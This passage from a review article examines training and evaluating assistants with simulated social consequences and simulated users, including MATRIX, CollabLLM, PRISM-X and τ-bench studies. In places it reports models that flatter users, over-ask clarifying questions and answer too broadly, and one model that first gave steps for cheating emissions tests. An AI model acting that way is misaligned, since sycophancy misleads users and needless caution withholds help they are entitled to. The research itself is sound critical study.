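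The model won more often than it lost in every comparison, though it was nearly level with RLCD on AdvBench. Its scores on two tests of general ability didn't fall. The comparison with Stable Alignment used a reduced version of that method because its training code was unavailable. For this version, Pang and colleagues collected the peer feedback and ratings from Wizard-Vicuna itself, then used ordinary fine-tuning on the highest-rated answers.

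Pang and colleagues told GPT-4 to reward helpfulness and detail as well as harmlessness. When they told it to consider only harmlessness, the win rate on HH-RLHF fell from 66% to 46% against RLCD and from 84% to 72% against RLAIF. Some of the advantage therefore came from more helpful and detailed answers.

The same may be true of the human ratings. Thirty-five volunteers each compared 25 pairs of answers to questions from SafeRLHF, giving 875 ratings for each of two model sizes. They preferred both the 13- and the 30-billion-parameter versions to GPT-4, and Pang and colleagues conclude that the smaller one matches human values better than GPT-4 does. But asked how to burn a car to destroy evidence, GPT-4 declined in one sentence, while the 30-billion-parameter model declined in four paragraphs about the law, air pollution and the danger of the fire spreading. It also misread the request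 and offered advice on protecting evidence. Neither answer would help a criminal, so if that pair is typical, the volunteers were choosing an explained refusal over a curt one. That preference is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of which model foresees harm better.

### Projecting advice through society

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a branching set of events in place of a scene with four characters, which can't show what happens when a company or a government acts on advice. In its example, an engineer's cars meet emissions standards only under controlled conditions. He asks the model how to write software that detects an emissions test and adjusts the engine until the test is over. The model's first answer gives the steps.

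A second model, the projector, takes the request and the answer and lists events that could follow, then events that could follow each of those, one level at a time. Each event gets a likelihood and a severity (low, medium or high) and a time (days, months or years after the advice). The search stops at a set depth or when every event at the current level is unlikely. In the emissions case, the projected events include an investigation of the software by regulators, then a public outcry over manipulated tests, and later a shift in public trust toward transparent emissions control.

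The framework keeps the most likely and most severe events and predicts which groups each would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities. The projector then describes the consequences and concerns from each group's point of view. The original model receives these comments with a summary of the main events and rewrites its answer. The revised answer strongly advises the engineer against manipulating the tests and explains what could happen if the engineer does.

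Developers can use the projection to revise an answer before the user sees it, or they can train the model on it. For training, Sun and colleagues ran the process on 12,000 prompts and used DPO to make the model favour the revised answers. Training avoids running the projection for each answer, which takes a lot of computation because the number of events grows exponentially with depth. With three successors per event, four levels contain 120 events.

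### The 100 indirect-harm scenarios

Existing safety tests mostly contain plainly harmful requests, so Sun and colleagues built a set of 100 prompts that have no overtly harmful content but where acting on the answer could still hurt someone later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts, which cover areas such as education, work, community life and relationships. A language model then proposed long-term consequences for each prompt, and human annotators checked whether the reasoning led to a harm recognisable by common sense before assigning the final label.

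The framework improved accuracy at identifying these prompts by more than 20% over methods such as step-by-step reasoning and debate. This result is the most direct evidence on foresight, but the test favours the method, because the annotators started from consequences suggested by a language model and the framework also uses a language model to suggest consequences. A harm that no model would suggest had little chance of entering the test. Sun and colleagues also report no separate rate of false alarms, so some of the gain could come from flagging more prompts of every kind.

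They used three existing tests as well, with GPT-4o as the judge. The figures are again the percentages of wins and losses.

| Use of the projection | Opponent | AdvBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revising each answer | Step-by-step reasoning | 95 / 1 | 83 / 9 | 61 / 28 |
| Revising each answer | Best of several answers | 95 / 2 | 77 / 13 | 52 / 31 |
| Revising each answer | Debate | 92 / 2 | 76 / 14 | 54 / 25 |
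| Training | Self-refinement | 33 / 6 | 57 / 11 | 36 / 21 |
| Training | RLAIF | 33 / 3 | 72 / 6 | 42 / 17 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise an average win rate of over 70%, which comes from revising each answer. After training, the model won an average of 42% of comparisons against self-refinement and 49% against RLAIF. It rarely lost, but more than 40% of the comparisons were ties.

In the first three rows, GPT-4o mini projected the consequences for a weaker Wizard-Vicuna model, so part of the benefit could have come from using a better model. Sun and colleagues checked this by using GPT-4o mini in both roles. Win rates on SafeRLHF dropped to between 61% and 71%, but the advantage remained. The method did worst on WildGuardMix, where many prompts contain a harmful request within a long story and the projector fails to track the request.

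Predicting the effects correctly also doesn't guarantee a good answer. In one failure, a user planning to rob a convenience store asked how long his cousin should wait in the car. The projector correctly identified that the robbery would affect residents, young people and police. The revised answer urged him to reconsider but still recommended keeping the wait as short as possible.

### Harms the model can't imagine

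A scene or projection can only contain harms that the model writing it can predict. If its training data contain little about a group of people, or if a technology is new, the simulated victims will be missing or complain about the wrong things. The quality of the simulator matters even for familiar harms. When a 7-billion-parameter model simulated the scenes for the largest Wizard-Vicuna model, the revised answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 47% of the time, compared with 66% when the largest model simulated its own.

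Pang and colleagues accept that MATRIX adds no new knowledge. They say its purpose is to activate what the model has learned about social norms but fails to apply. Sun and colleagues add that a pretrained model has absorbed wider experience than any individual annotator. On this view, predicting only known kinds of harm is still useful, because a lot of bad advice repeats old mistakes.

Newer evidence supports the premise that models contain more knowledge about harm than they apply. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tests models on requests that are dangerous because of a hazard shown in a picture. GPT-5.1 failed on 34.5% of these requests, but on only 1.5% when they were rewritten to state a malicious purpose. However, written safety policies also sharply reduced failures in two open models. If a suitable rule can make a model apply the same knowledge, a simulation has to do better than the rule to be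 worth using. Neither MATRIX nor Sun and colleagues' framework has been compared with rules written for each category of harm.

Looking for harm in every request can make a model too cautious. Suppose 2% of ordinary requests carry a hidden danger, and a simulator detects 80% of those but also objects to 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it raises 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones. Both methods prompt the simulated characters and groups about harms and concerns but not about benefits, which makes overcaution more likely. Neither study measured how often its method objects to harmless requests.

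### Checking projections against events

Pang and colleagues never compared a simulated scene with a real one. Sun and colleagues made one informal check with the emissions example, which is the Volkswagen scandal with the names and dates removed. The projector predicted an investigation and a public outcry, and both happened. But a model trained on years of news about the scandal could easily recognise it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that telling a model to disregard what it knows is a poor substitute for real ignorance, and removing the names may work no better when the details identify the case. The printed projection also concentrates on legal trouble and public trust, and omits the people who breathed the extra exhaust.

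Sun and colleagues found that 72% of the errors in projections were causal, meaning one event would not plausibly lead to the next. They also acknowledge that the framework doesn't model uncertainty along a chain of events. A chain can look convincing at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. For example, if each of five events has an 80% chance of following from the last, the full sequence has a 33% chance.

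Large social simulations have the same problem. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies that used language models as simulated people, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone for validation. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) reports that some platforms now compare their output with surveys or economic data, and *SocioVerse2* (2026) checks that its simulator reproduces known social dynamics before applying it to policy questions. These checks can rule out a bad simulator, but one that passes may still reproduce a familiar pattern for the wrong reasons. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends using such simulations to find patterns and suggest hypotheses, because the agents tend to behave like one average person, which is a particular weakness when one model has to represent several different groups.

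Tests of simulated effects against real ones come mainly from public policy. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on policies whose effects economists had already measured. In 26 cases, the model had to say whether an outcome rose, fell or showed no significant change. Accuracy ranged from 52% for GPT-4.1 to 94% for GPT-5.2, both newer than GPT-4o mini, so the choice of simulator makes a large difference.

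Reasoning step by step raised average accuracy on these cases from 72% to 93%, which is encouraging for methods that spell out consequences. But accuracy was only 84% on the eight cases with counter-intuitive results, compared with about 97% on the other 18. In one of the eight, fining parents who collected their children late from daycare led more parents to be late. Across all models and prompts, only 39% of answers to this case were correct. Taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy on counter-intuitive cases by just three points, so a developer who reran a simulation would usually see the same mistake again. The cases also came from well-known studies that were probably covered in the models' training data, and effects that nobody has measured yet should be harder to predict.

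A stricter test hides the outcome from the model and estimates what would have happened without the policy. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this with 40 forecasts about rule changes to crowdsourced fact-checking on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Both the models and the 12 people making forecasts see only data from before each change. The researchers then compare activity in the first two weeks, and in the second and third months, with a statistical estimate of activity under the old rules. The 40 questions come from only five rule changes, so they provide much less independent evidence than 40 independent questions would.

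Le and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to testing role-playing itself. The task is to predict whom an AI policy affects and whether it helps or harms them, with training cases from before 2024 and test cases from later. The researchers gave the same evidence to one model that considered everyone together and to separate agents that each played one affected party, with and without communication. A model they fine-tuned on the record of earlier policies predicted the effects best. The agents did make it easier to see how a policy might lead to an effect, for example through coalitions that the researchers could check against real commitments. For a developer who wants accurate warnings about harm to others, records of how past decisions affected people look more useful than additional role-playing agents.

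## Simulated users: training over whole conversations

RLHS and the social simulations deal with what happens after an assistant has given its advice. They don't target a problem that arises during the conversation, when the assistant misreads a vague request and the user needs several messages to correct the misunderstanding. With a user simulator, developers can train on those later messages too and reward a reply based on the exchange it leads to.

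### Guessing and asking

Suppose the brother asks the assistant to write a message to his sister about missing the party, without saying whether he wants to apologise or to explain that he had to work. The assistant can guess and write a full apology, or ask which he wants. A rater who compares these replies sees a finished message next to a question, and will often prefer the message.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary preference data teach models to guess in this way. Raters see only the conversation up to the reply they are judging, so they can't tell whether a question would have led to a better result. *STaR-GATE* (2024) cites earlier research consistent with this, which found that RLHF was associated with fewer follow-up questions.

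*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) looked for the pattern in real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users clarified in 6% of their messages and the assistants in only 2% of theirs. People who played the assistant in a comparison dataset clarified just as rarely, but chatbot users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages, compared with 3% when the assistant was a person. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. The chatbots also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their replies.

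Misunderstandings tend to continue. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of all user messages dealt with a misunderstanding, but 30% did when the previous message had too. A rating of the first reply leaves out most of the harm they cause.

### Crediting a reply for what follows

Zhang and colleagues score a clarifying question by how well the model answers after the user replies. They used search questions to which annotators had given different correct answers, and treated each answer as what one simulated user wanted. If the model asks a clarifying question, each user replies with their own answer in mind, and the model then answers the search question. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted.

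For example, if three of five people who ask about "football" mean soccer, a direct answer about soccer scores 0.6, while a question that separates the two groups can score 1. If all five mean soccer, both replies can score 1. Ties go to the direct answer, so the model doesn't learn to ask when there is nothing to clear up. Training three models on these labels improved the match between the models' answers and the users' answers by 4 to 5% over standard labels.

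Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, apply the idea to longer tasks, in which a user needs help with a document, a program or a mathematics problem. For each reply the model might give, the simulator and the model continue the conversation for up to two more exchanges. They do this three times, because the conversation could go in different directions, and the reply's reward is the average over these possible futures:

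$$\mathrm{MR}(m)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{futures}}\big[\,S-\min(\lambda T,\,1)+I\,\big]$$

Here $m$ is the reply. $S$ measures task success by comparing the final document, program or answer with a reference solution. $T$, the method's measure of the user's effort, is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the user has to read and write, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each token. $I$ is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the assistant engages with the user. PPO can optimize the rewards directly, or the rewards can be used to rank the candidate replies and produce preference data for DPO.

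Wu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to play the user. They gave it the user's goal, such as an existing article that the finished document should resemble, and told it to keep early requests vague, make occasional mistakes and mention personal preferences. The vague requests build in a reason to ask clarifying questions.

The small example below uses the brother's request, with invented scores and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the value Wu and colleagues used for code and mathematics.

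| Reply and what follows | Task success | Tokens | Engagement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, scored at once | 0.5 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Question, scored at once | 0 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Draft, after two rounds of corrections | 0.8 | 600 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| Question, if he answers it | 0.9 | 400 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| Question, if he replies "just write it" | 0.6 | 600 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

If scoring stops after one reply, the draft scores higher than the question. Now suppose scoring covers three turns, and the simulated brother answers the question in two of the three futures and brushes it off in the third. The question then averages 1.03, compared with 0.80 for the draft. If he answers in only one future, the question's average falls to 0.77, and the draft scores higher again. What the assistant learns therefore depends on how readily the simulated user answers questions, and a simulator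 that answers more readily than real people would train the assistant to ask too many.

### CollabLLM with simulated and real users

In simulated tests, Wu and colleagues compared their trained version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against the original model prompted to ask questions. Training with online DPO raised accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 12.5% to 16.5% and the share of programs that passed their tests from 11% to 13%. The judge's engagement score for document writing rose from 62 to 92 out of 100, but engagement was part of the training reward, so we would expect a large rise. A version trained on document writing with the same three reward components, but without simulating future turns, did worse, which is good evidence that looking ahead helped.

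The model also learned to ask for clarification too often. On a set of questions unlike those in its training, it asked for clarification on about 28% of the clear ones, compared with about 10% for the original Llama model. It also asked on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person worked for at least eight turns with the trained model, the original Llama model or the Llama model with the prompt. They report that the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original. People rated their documents 8.50 out of 10 on average. Ratings of the original model fell as conversations went on, while those of the trained model rose. One user of the original complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and one user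 of the trained model complained of having to repeat information.

The satisfaction figure appears to be a difference in percentage points. With the trained model, 56.9% of people rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% with the original, a gap of exactly 17.6 points. The published percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people, which would give the gap a margin of error of about 18 points. The study is encouraging, but chance could explain the satisfaction result.

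The study also can't show how much the simulator mattered. Neither of the other assistants had extra training on these tasks, so the improvement could have come from the reward, practice at writing documents, or the simulated users.

### Changing only the simulator

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the simulated user. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulators but the same judges, scoring instructions and algorithm. They then evaluated each simulator by how well the assistant trained with it did with real people.

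The assistant was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. All the simulators in the main comparison were built from one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- The plain role-player follows a prompt taken from CollabLLM and invents the whole of the user's side.
- The role-player with real openings takes the first message from a real conversation and invents the rest.
- The role-player with personas also starts from a real message, but gets a random description of its behaviour, such as being impatient or typing carelessly.
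- The fine-tuned simulator learned to write users' messages from about 269,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. It also starts from a real message.

Each simulated user has an aim, a short summary of what the real person wanted from the conversation. The assistant isn't given the aim and has to infer it. After at most five exchanges, two judge models read the conversation and the aim, then score the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. Having the aim lets the judges mark down a polished answer to the wrong request. The training algorithm, GRPO, runs five conversations from the same starting point and makes the assistant's replies in the higher-scoring ones more likely.

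One training run used about 100,000 conversations. People in the later study took a median of 78 seconds to write a message, so writing the user's side of a five-turn conversation would take about six and a half minutes. At the study's pay rate of $15 an hour, 100,000 such conversations would cost roughly $160,000 per run, excluding the cost of rating them.

To test with real people, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants for the same kinds of writing task as in the CollabLLM study. For at least five turns, each participant saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the better one. A win rate of 50% means people had no overall preference.

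| Assistant trained with | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | Original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | Original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | Assistant trained with the plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the plain role-player therefore had no detectable benefit for real people, even though the judges' scores had risen sharply during training. Training with the fine-tuned simulator had a moderate benefit. Participants often described the resulting assistant as more personal and more attentive to the conversation, though some found its replies too long or too literary.

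This doesn't refute the CollabLLM study, in which a role-playing simulator seemed to help. Wu and colleagues trained a larger model on document writing and rewarded it for matching a reference document. Their participants also stayed with one assistant throughout. In the study by Suh and colleagues, people chose between single replies, and the conversation continued from whichever they preferred. Because they voted immediately, an assistant got little credit for a question that would have helped two turns later.

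### Realism, size and type of task

The participants tested only the plain role-player, which differs from the fine-tuned simulator in both its opening and later messages. An automated test, WildBench, compared all the simulators. It contains 1,024 demanding tasks from WildChat conversations that the researchers had kept out of training, and each task has a checklist of about 11 requirements. Three new judge models decided which requirements a reply met.

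| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate over the original assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-player, 14B | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real openings, 14B | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with personas, 14B | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| The same, newer 14B model | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| The same, newer 32B model | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned, 7B | 60.7% | 67.9% |
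| Fine-tuned, 14B | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned, 32B | 64.8% | 75.0% |

Real openings and personas close about half the gap between the plain role-player and the fine-tuned simulator of the same size. The rest must come from how the simulated users continue the conversation after the first message. WildBench is somewhat biased towards the fine-tuned simulator because its tasks come from the collection the simulator was trained on, but the study with new participants found a difference in the same direction.

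Basing the role-player on a larger and more capable model brought no clear gain. The assistant trained with the newer 32-billion-parameter role-player beat the one trained with the original role-player using personas 52.3% of the time, within the margin of error. Fine-tuned simulators improved with size. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter version beat the one trained with the 14-billion version in 56.8% of comparisons. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without behaving more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model captures more of what real users do.

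The benefit depended on the task. Compared with the plain role-player, the fine-tuned simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role play and 10.2 in editing. In mathematics and coding, the difference was not statistically significant. Suh and colleagues argue that success in those areas depends mostly on whether the model can solve the problem, while a piece of writing has to suit the person who asked for it. The reward may also contribute, since the judges scored general helpfulness without running the code.

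### The user as the environment

Reinforcement learning trains an agent in an environment that responds to each action with a new situation. For an assistant, the action is a reply, and the new situation is the conversation after the user has responded. Suh and colleagues therefore treat the simulated user as the environment and attribute their results to how varied it is.

A role-player tends to be cooperative and predictable. If the assistant sends a long draft with headings, the role-player acting as the brother might thank it and ask for a warmer ending. After thousands of such conversations, the assistant learns that long drafts with headings lead to polite, well-specified requests. A real brother might write "no, shorter", change the subject or not say what he wants changed. The assistant has had little practice with those messages, and each poor reply can make the conversation even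 less familiar.

Suh and colleagues tested this account by pairing each trained assistant with simulators that were not used to train it. The scores come from the judges and are rescaled to 100.

| Simulator in the test | Original assistant | Trained with the plain role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
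| Fine-tuned on later chats | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the plain role-player gained 20 points when tested with that role-player but only 12 with the fine-tuned simulators. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator matched it on the role-player, despite not having trained with it. A developer who tested only with the role-player would have judged the two assistants equal. Testing an assistant with a simulator it wasn't trained with is therefore an easy check to run before a study with people.

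In a similar test, Suh and colleagues compared the fine-tuned simulator with the role-player given real openings, turn by turn. The gap between the two trained assistants grew as conversations got longer when the test user was the fine-tuned simulator, but stayed roughly constant when it was the role-player. We would expect this if unfamiliar user replies push an assistant further and further from the situations it has practised.

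A fine-tuned simulator has a similar weakness because it learned how people respond to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Like a fixed world model, it can become less reliable as training changes the assistant. Suh and colleagues propose starting at many different points in real conversations and simulating only a few turns from each, but the assistant would then get less credit for questions that take more turns to prove useful.

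The experiment was also small. The assistants had 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may have less to gain. A repeat with 1.5-billion-parameter assistants gave the same ranking on WildBench. All the conversations were in English. The rewards came from language models, so every version of the assistant could have learned those models' biases. However, the main result is unlikely to reflect only the training judges' biases, because different judges scored the assistants on WildBench and real people then evaluated them.

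### The need for real conversations

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without any simulator. It wrote single replies to real WildChat conversations that had been cut off at various points, and the usual judges scored each reply. On WildBench, this assistant met 61.0% of the requirements, compared with 61.5% for the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator, and the two were level in direct comparisons. The simulator-free assistant beat every assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter role-players, winning 57% to 63% of the time.

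WildBench suits this method because it asks for one reply to a fixed conversation and doesn't measure how well an assistant steers a conversation. In full conversations with simulated users, training with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. No real people compared the two. So far, the only evidence that a simulated user adds anything to the real conversations it learned from is small differences in scores given by language models.

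A newer paper, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), also found modest differences between simulators. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with 4-billion-parameter simulators. Before training, the assistant met 28.8% of WildBench's requirements. When a separate judge supplied the reward, it met 39.8% after training with a role-player and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned simulator. With a fine-tuned simulator that also rated each reply itself, the figure was 41.4%, and training took less than half the computation because it needed no separate judge. Suh and colleagues also got better results with fine-tuned simulators, but their advantage was much larger, at five points for an assistant of the same size with real openings. Naous and colleagues' smaller simulators may partly explain the difference. They did not test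 the trained assistants with people.

Simulated users can replace the people who would otherwise hold 100,000 practice conversations, but the best results still depended on records of people using a chatbot for their own purposes. WildChat's users agreed to share those records in return for free access to the models. A company with a popular assistant has many more such records, if its users allow it to train on them. The developer of a new kind of product has none and will probably use role-play instead.

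A simulator trained on conversations from one setting may not work well in another. Suh and colleagues expect that their fine-tuned simulator would struggle to play a customer who needs help with a booking or a refund. People describe such problems differently than they ask ChatGPT for an essay, and the simulator would have to follow long task instructions of a kind it never saw in training. Developers who want to simulate customers realistically will probably have to collect conversations with real customers first.

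## How closely simulated people match real ones

Suh and colleagues judged user simulators by the assistants those simulators helped train. A more direct test is to give a simulator and a real person the same task, then compare what they write and which answers they prefer. Several studies did this in 2026 and found that simulators reproduced overall results fairly well but predicted individuals poorly.

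### A simulated double for each participant

The closest comparison comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. They went back to 530 people in 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers in 2023 for an earlier dataset, PRISM. Each person talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model trained with DPO on everyone's 2023 ratings
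- a personalised version, which also learned a short numerical code for each person from their own ratings
- a Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt

People did this four times, talking about anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. After each round they ranked the models.

GPT-4o then played every participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, their values, and their own description of how an AI should behave. In one condition, it read the person's four real conversations and then ranked the models. In the other, it received the same instructions as the person, held its own conversations and then ranked the models. The second condition is harder but closer to how developers use simulated users.

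| Agreement with the person's ranking | GPT-4o judging the person's conversations | GPT-4o holding its own | The person's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Pairs of models in the same order (approximate) | 61% | 56% | 79% |
| Same favourite | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Random rankings give 0 on average, and identical rankings give 1. Four models form six pairs.

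The last column shows how consistent people were with themselves, which Kirk and colleagues measured by comparing each person's ranking of the conversations with the ratings from 0 to 100 that the same person gave them. People gave both in the same sitting, so a repeat a month later would probably show less consistency. Even so, the simulators fell far short of that consistency. The odds that Kirk and colleagues report imply that people ranked the personalised model first about a third of the time, so always guessing that model would have identified the favourite about as often as GPT-4o did after holding its own conversations.

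The overall results matched much better. Kirk and colleagues pooled the rankings to estimate each model's strength, and the simulated and human estimates correlated at 0.99 in the judging condition and 0.98 in the conversing one. The conversing simulator ranked all four models in the same order as people did, while the judging simulator swapped the top two, which were nearly level in the human rankings. A correlation over four models is weak evidence by itself, but AlpacaFarm's simulated raters also reproduced human rankings of training methods well.

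### How individual errors cancel out

Suppose 1,000 people compare two assistants, and 600 prefer A while 400 prefer B. A simulator plays each person. It picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 30% of the time when A comes second, whoever it is playing. If the order is random, it picks A 60% of the time overall, exactly as people do. But its choice has no connection to the person's, so the chance that the two match is

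$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$$

The simulator gets the overall result right and is wrong about 480 people.

The 60% figure doesn't show how many people's preferences the simulator predicted correctly. Of the 1,000 people, 600 prefer A and 400 prefer B. A simulator that was right about everyone would pick A 60% of the time. So would one that picked A for all 400 who prefer B and for just 200 of those who prefer A, although it would be right about only those 200 people.

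Position bias had a similar effect in PRISM-X. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model in its prompt best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time. People ranked the model in each of the four positions best between 23% and 29% of the time. Random ordering kept the bias from favouring any one model in the overall results, but the bias still made individual rankings less accurate.

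Developers can tolerate errors like these when choosing one assistant for everybody, and researchers can tolerate them when deciding which of two training methods to test with real people. Developers can also tolerate them when training a general reward model, if the errors are random and there are plenty of labels.

Personalisation is much more sensitive to a simulator's errors about individuals. If the developer in the example gave each person the assistant the simulator picked for them, 520 people would get the one they prefer, compared with 600 if everyone got A. Personalising with a simulator can therefore be worse than not personalising, even when the simulator's overall results are perfect.

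### Different conversations

The simulated participants also chose different topics. They favoured general policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration to the UK, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and news from after GPT-4o's training data ended. Real people also differed more from one another. The gap was largest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people's messages varied most and the simulated ones were similar to one another.

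A language model scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. People averaged 7.3 for naturalness and simulated users 2.3, because people wrote in fragments and made mistakes while GPT-4o, which played the simulated users, wrote polished paragraphs. Simulated users also flattered the assistant more (3.4, compared with 1.2) and repeated more details from their own profiles (3.6 and 1.4).

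These differences changed how the conversations developed. The model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply when a real user became more flattering, but slightly less sycophantic when a simulated user did. A developer who used these simulators to study how sycophancy builds up over a conversation would therefore miss one way it happens with people.

Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with a prompting method they describe as common but fairly simple, so their results don't set a limit on what newer simulators can do.

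### Human preferences as the standard

Even a perfect match with human preferences would bring problems. People liked the two models trained on PRISM ratings best, but training also increased the models' sycophancy by 0.50 points on a 10-point scale and their relationship-seeking, which means acting as a friend rather than a tool, by 0.63 points. With answer length and other traits held constant, an extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, and an extra point of relationship-seeking with a rating 1.11 points higher.

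People rewarded specificity as well as flattery. Training also made answers 0.46 points more specific, and each point of specificity went with a rating 4.88 points higher. Multiplying the estimates suggests that the extra specificity accounted for about 2 points out of 100 and the extra sycophancy for about 1. These are correlations, so they don't prove what caused the ratings. The simulated users rewarded sycophancy about as much as real people did, so using them in training would have preserved this fault.

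### Customers who make the job easy

A simulated customer has to give a customer service agent the information needed to complete a task. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon tested this with τ-bench, a set of 165 tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. They had 451 people play the customer, with three people attempting each task, and then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

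| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A real customer asking for help with a return might give only a first name, while a simulator would often add an email address, an order number and a date unprompted. Simulators were also less likely to accuse the agent of being unreasonable and more likely to suggest trying something else. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and a higher share with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

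*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes a way to compare how much simulated and real users contribute to a conversation. A language model lists the key facts in each conversation and notes whether the user or the agent supplied each one. The measure is the odds that a simulated user supplied a fact divided by the odds that a real user did, which would be 1 for a faithful simulator. If simulated users supply 80% of the facts and real users 60%, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the ratio is about 2.7.

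The simulators also generally rated the service more highly than people did. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, although it rated task success slightly lower than people did. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check marked as failures. The success rates above are therefore useful for comparing simulators but are a poor measure of how many customers were satisfied.

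Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, success rates and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. People from different groups scored 92.7 against one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Stronger models were not reliably better simulators, except among OpenAI's GPT models. In a small trial with 50 tasks, the team rewrote a simulator's prompt to correct the faults they had found. Some behaviour became more realistic, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They conclude that fixing one habit can make others worse, but they don't rule out that prompting could work.

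### Some users are harder to simulate

An average can also hide errors about whole groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those the agent always failed with a simulated user to those it always completed, so the average success rate with simulated users was about 50%.

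American speakers of standard English had almost the same average, 50.6%. But when Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated and real results at each difficulty level, they found a typical gap of 11.7 percentage points. The agent did better with real people than with simulated ones at some levels and worse at others, so the differences cancelled out in the average.

Some of that gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by only five runs each. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time, so the agent would seem to do surprisingly well on the "impossible" tasks when working with people.

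For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent's success rate was 39.4%, and the typical gap from the simulation was 20.3 points. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rate was 33.4% for these speakers and 52.1% for standard English speakers, although the first figure comes from 22 people. Different tasks can't explain the differences between groups, because everyone did tasks from the same set. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A company that tested its agent only with simulated users would not have learned that it served some customers much worse than others.

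Testing an agent on simulated users might lead its developers to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people, and judged who was at fault in each. With simulated users, the agent alone was at fault in 49% of failures and the user in 40%. With real people, the agent alone was at fault in 24% and the user in 62%, often because the user had misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. Real customers make such mistakes too, so an agent has to be able to handle them.

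### Sounding like a customer and deciding like one

Participants in both studies had instructions to complete a task. Someone told to book a flight can get annoyed, but can't decide not to travel. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) therefore distinguishes communicative fidelity (whether a simulator writes like a person) from decision fidelity (whether it makes the same choices as a person).

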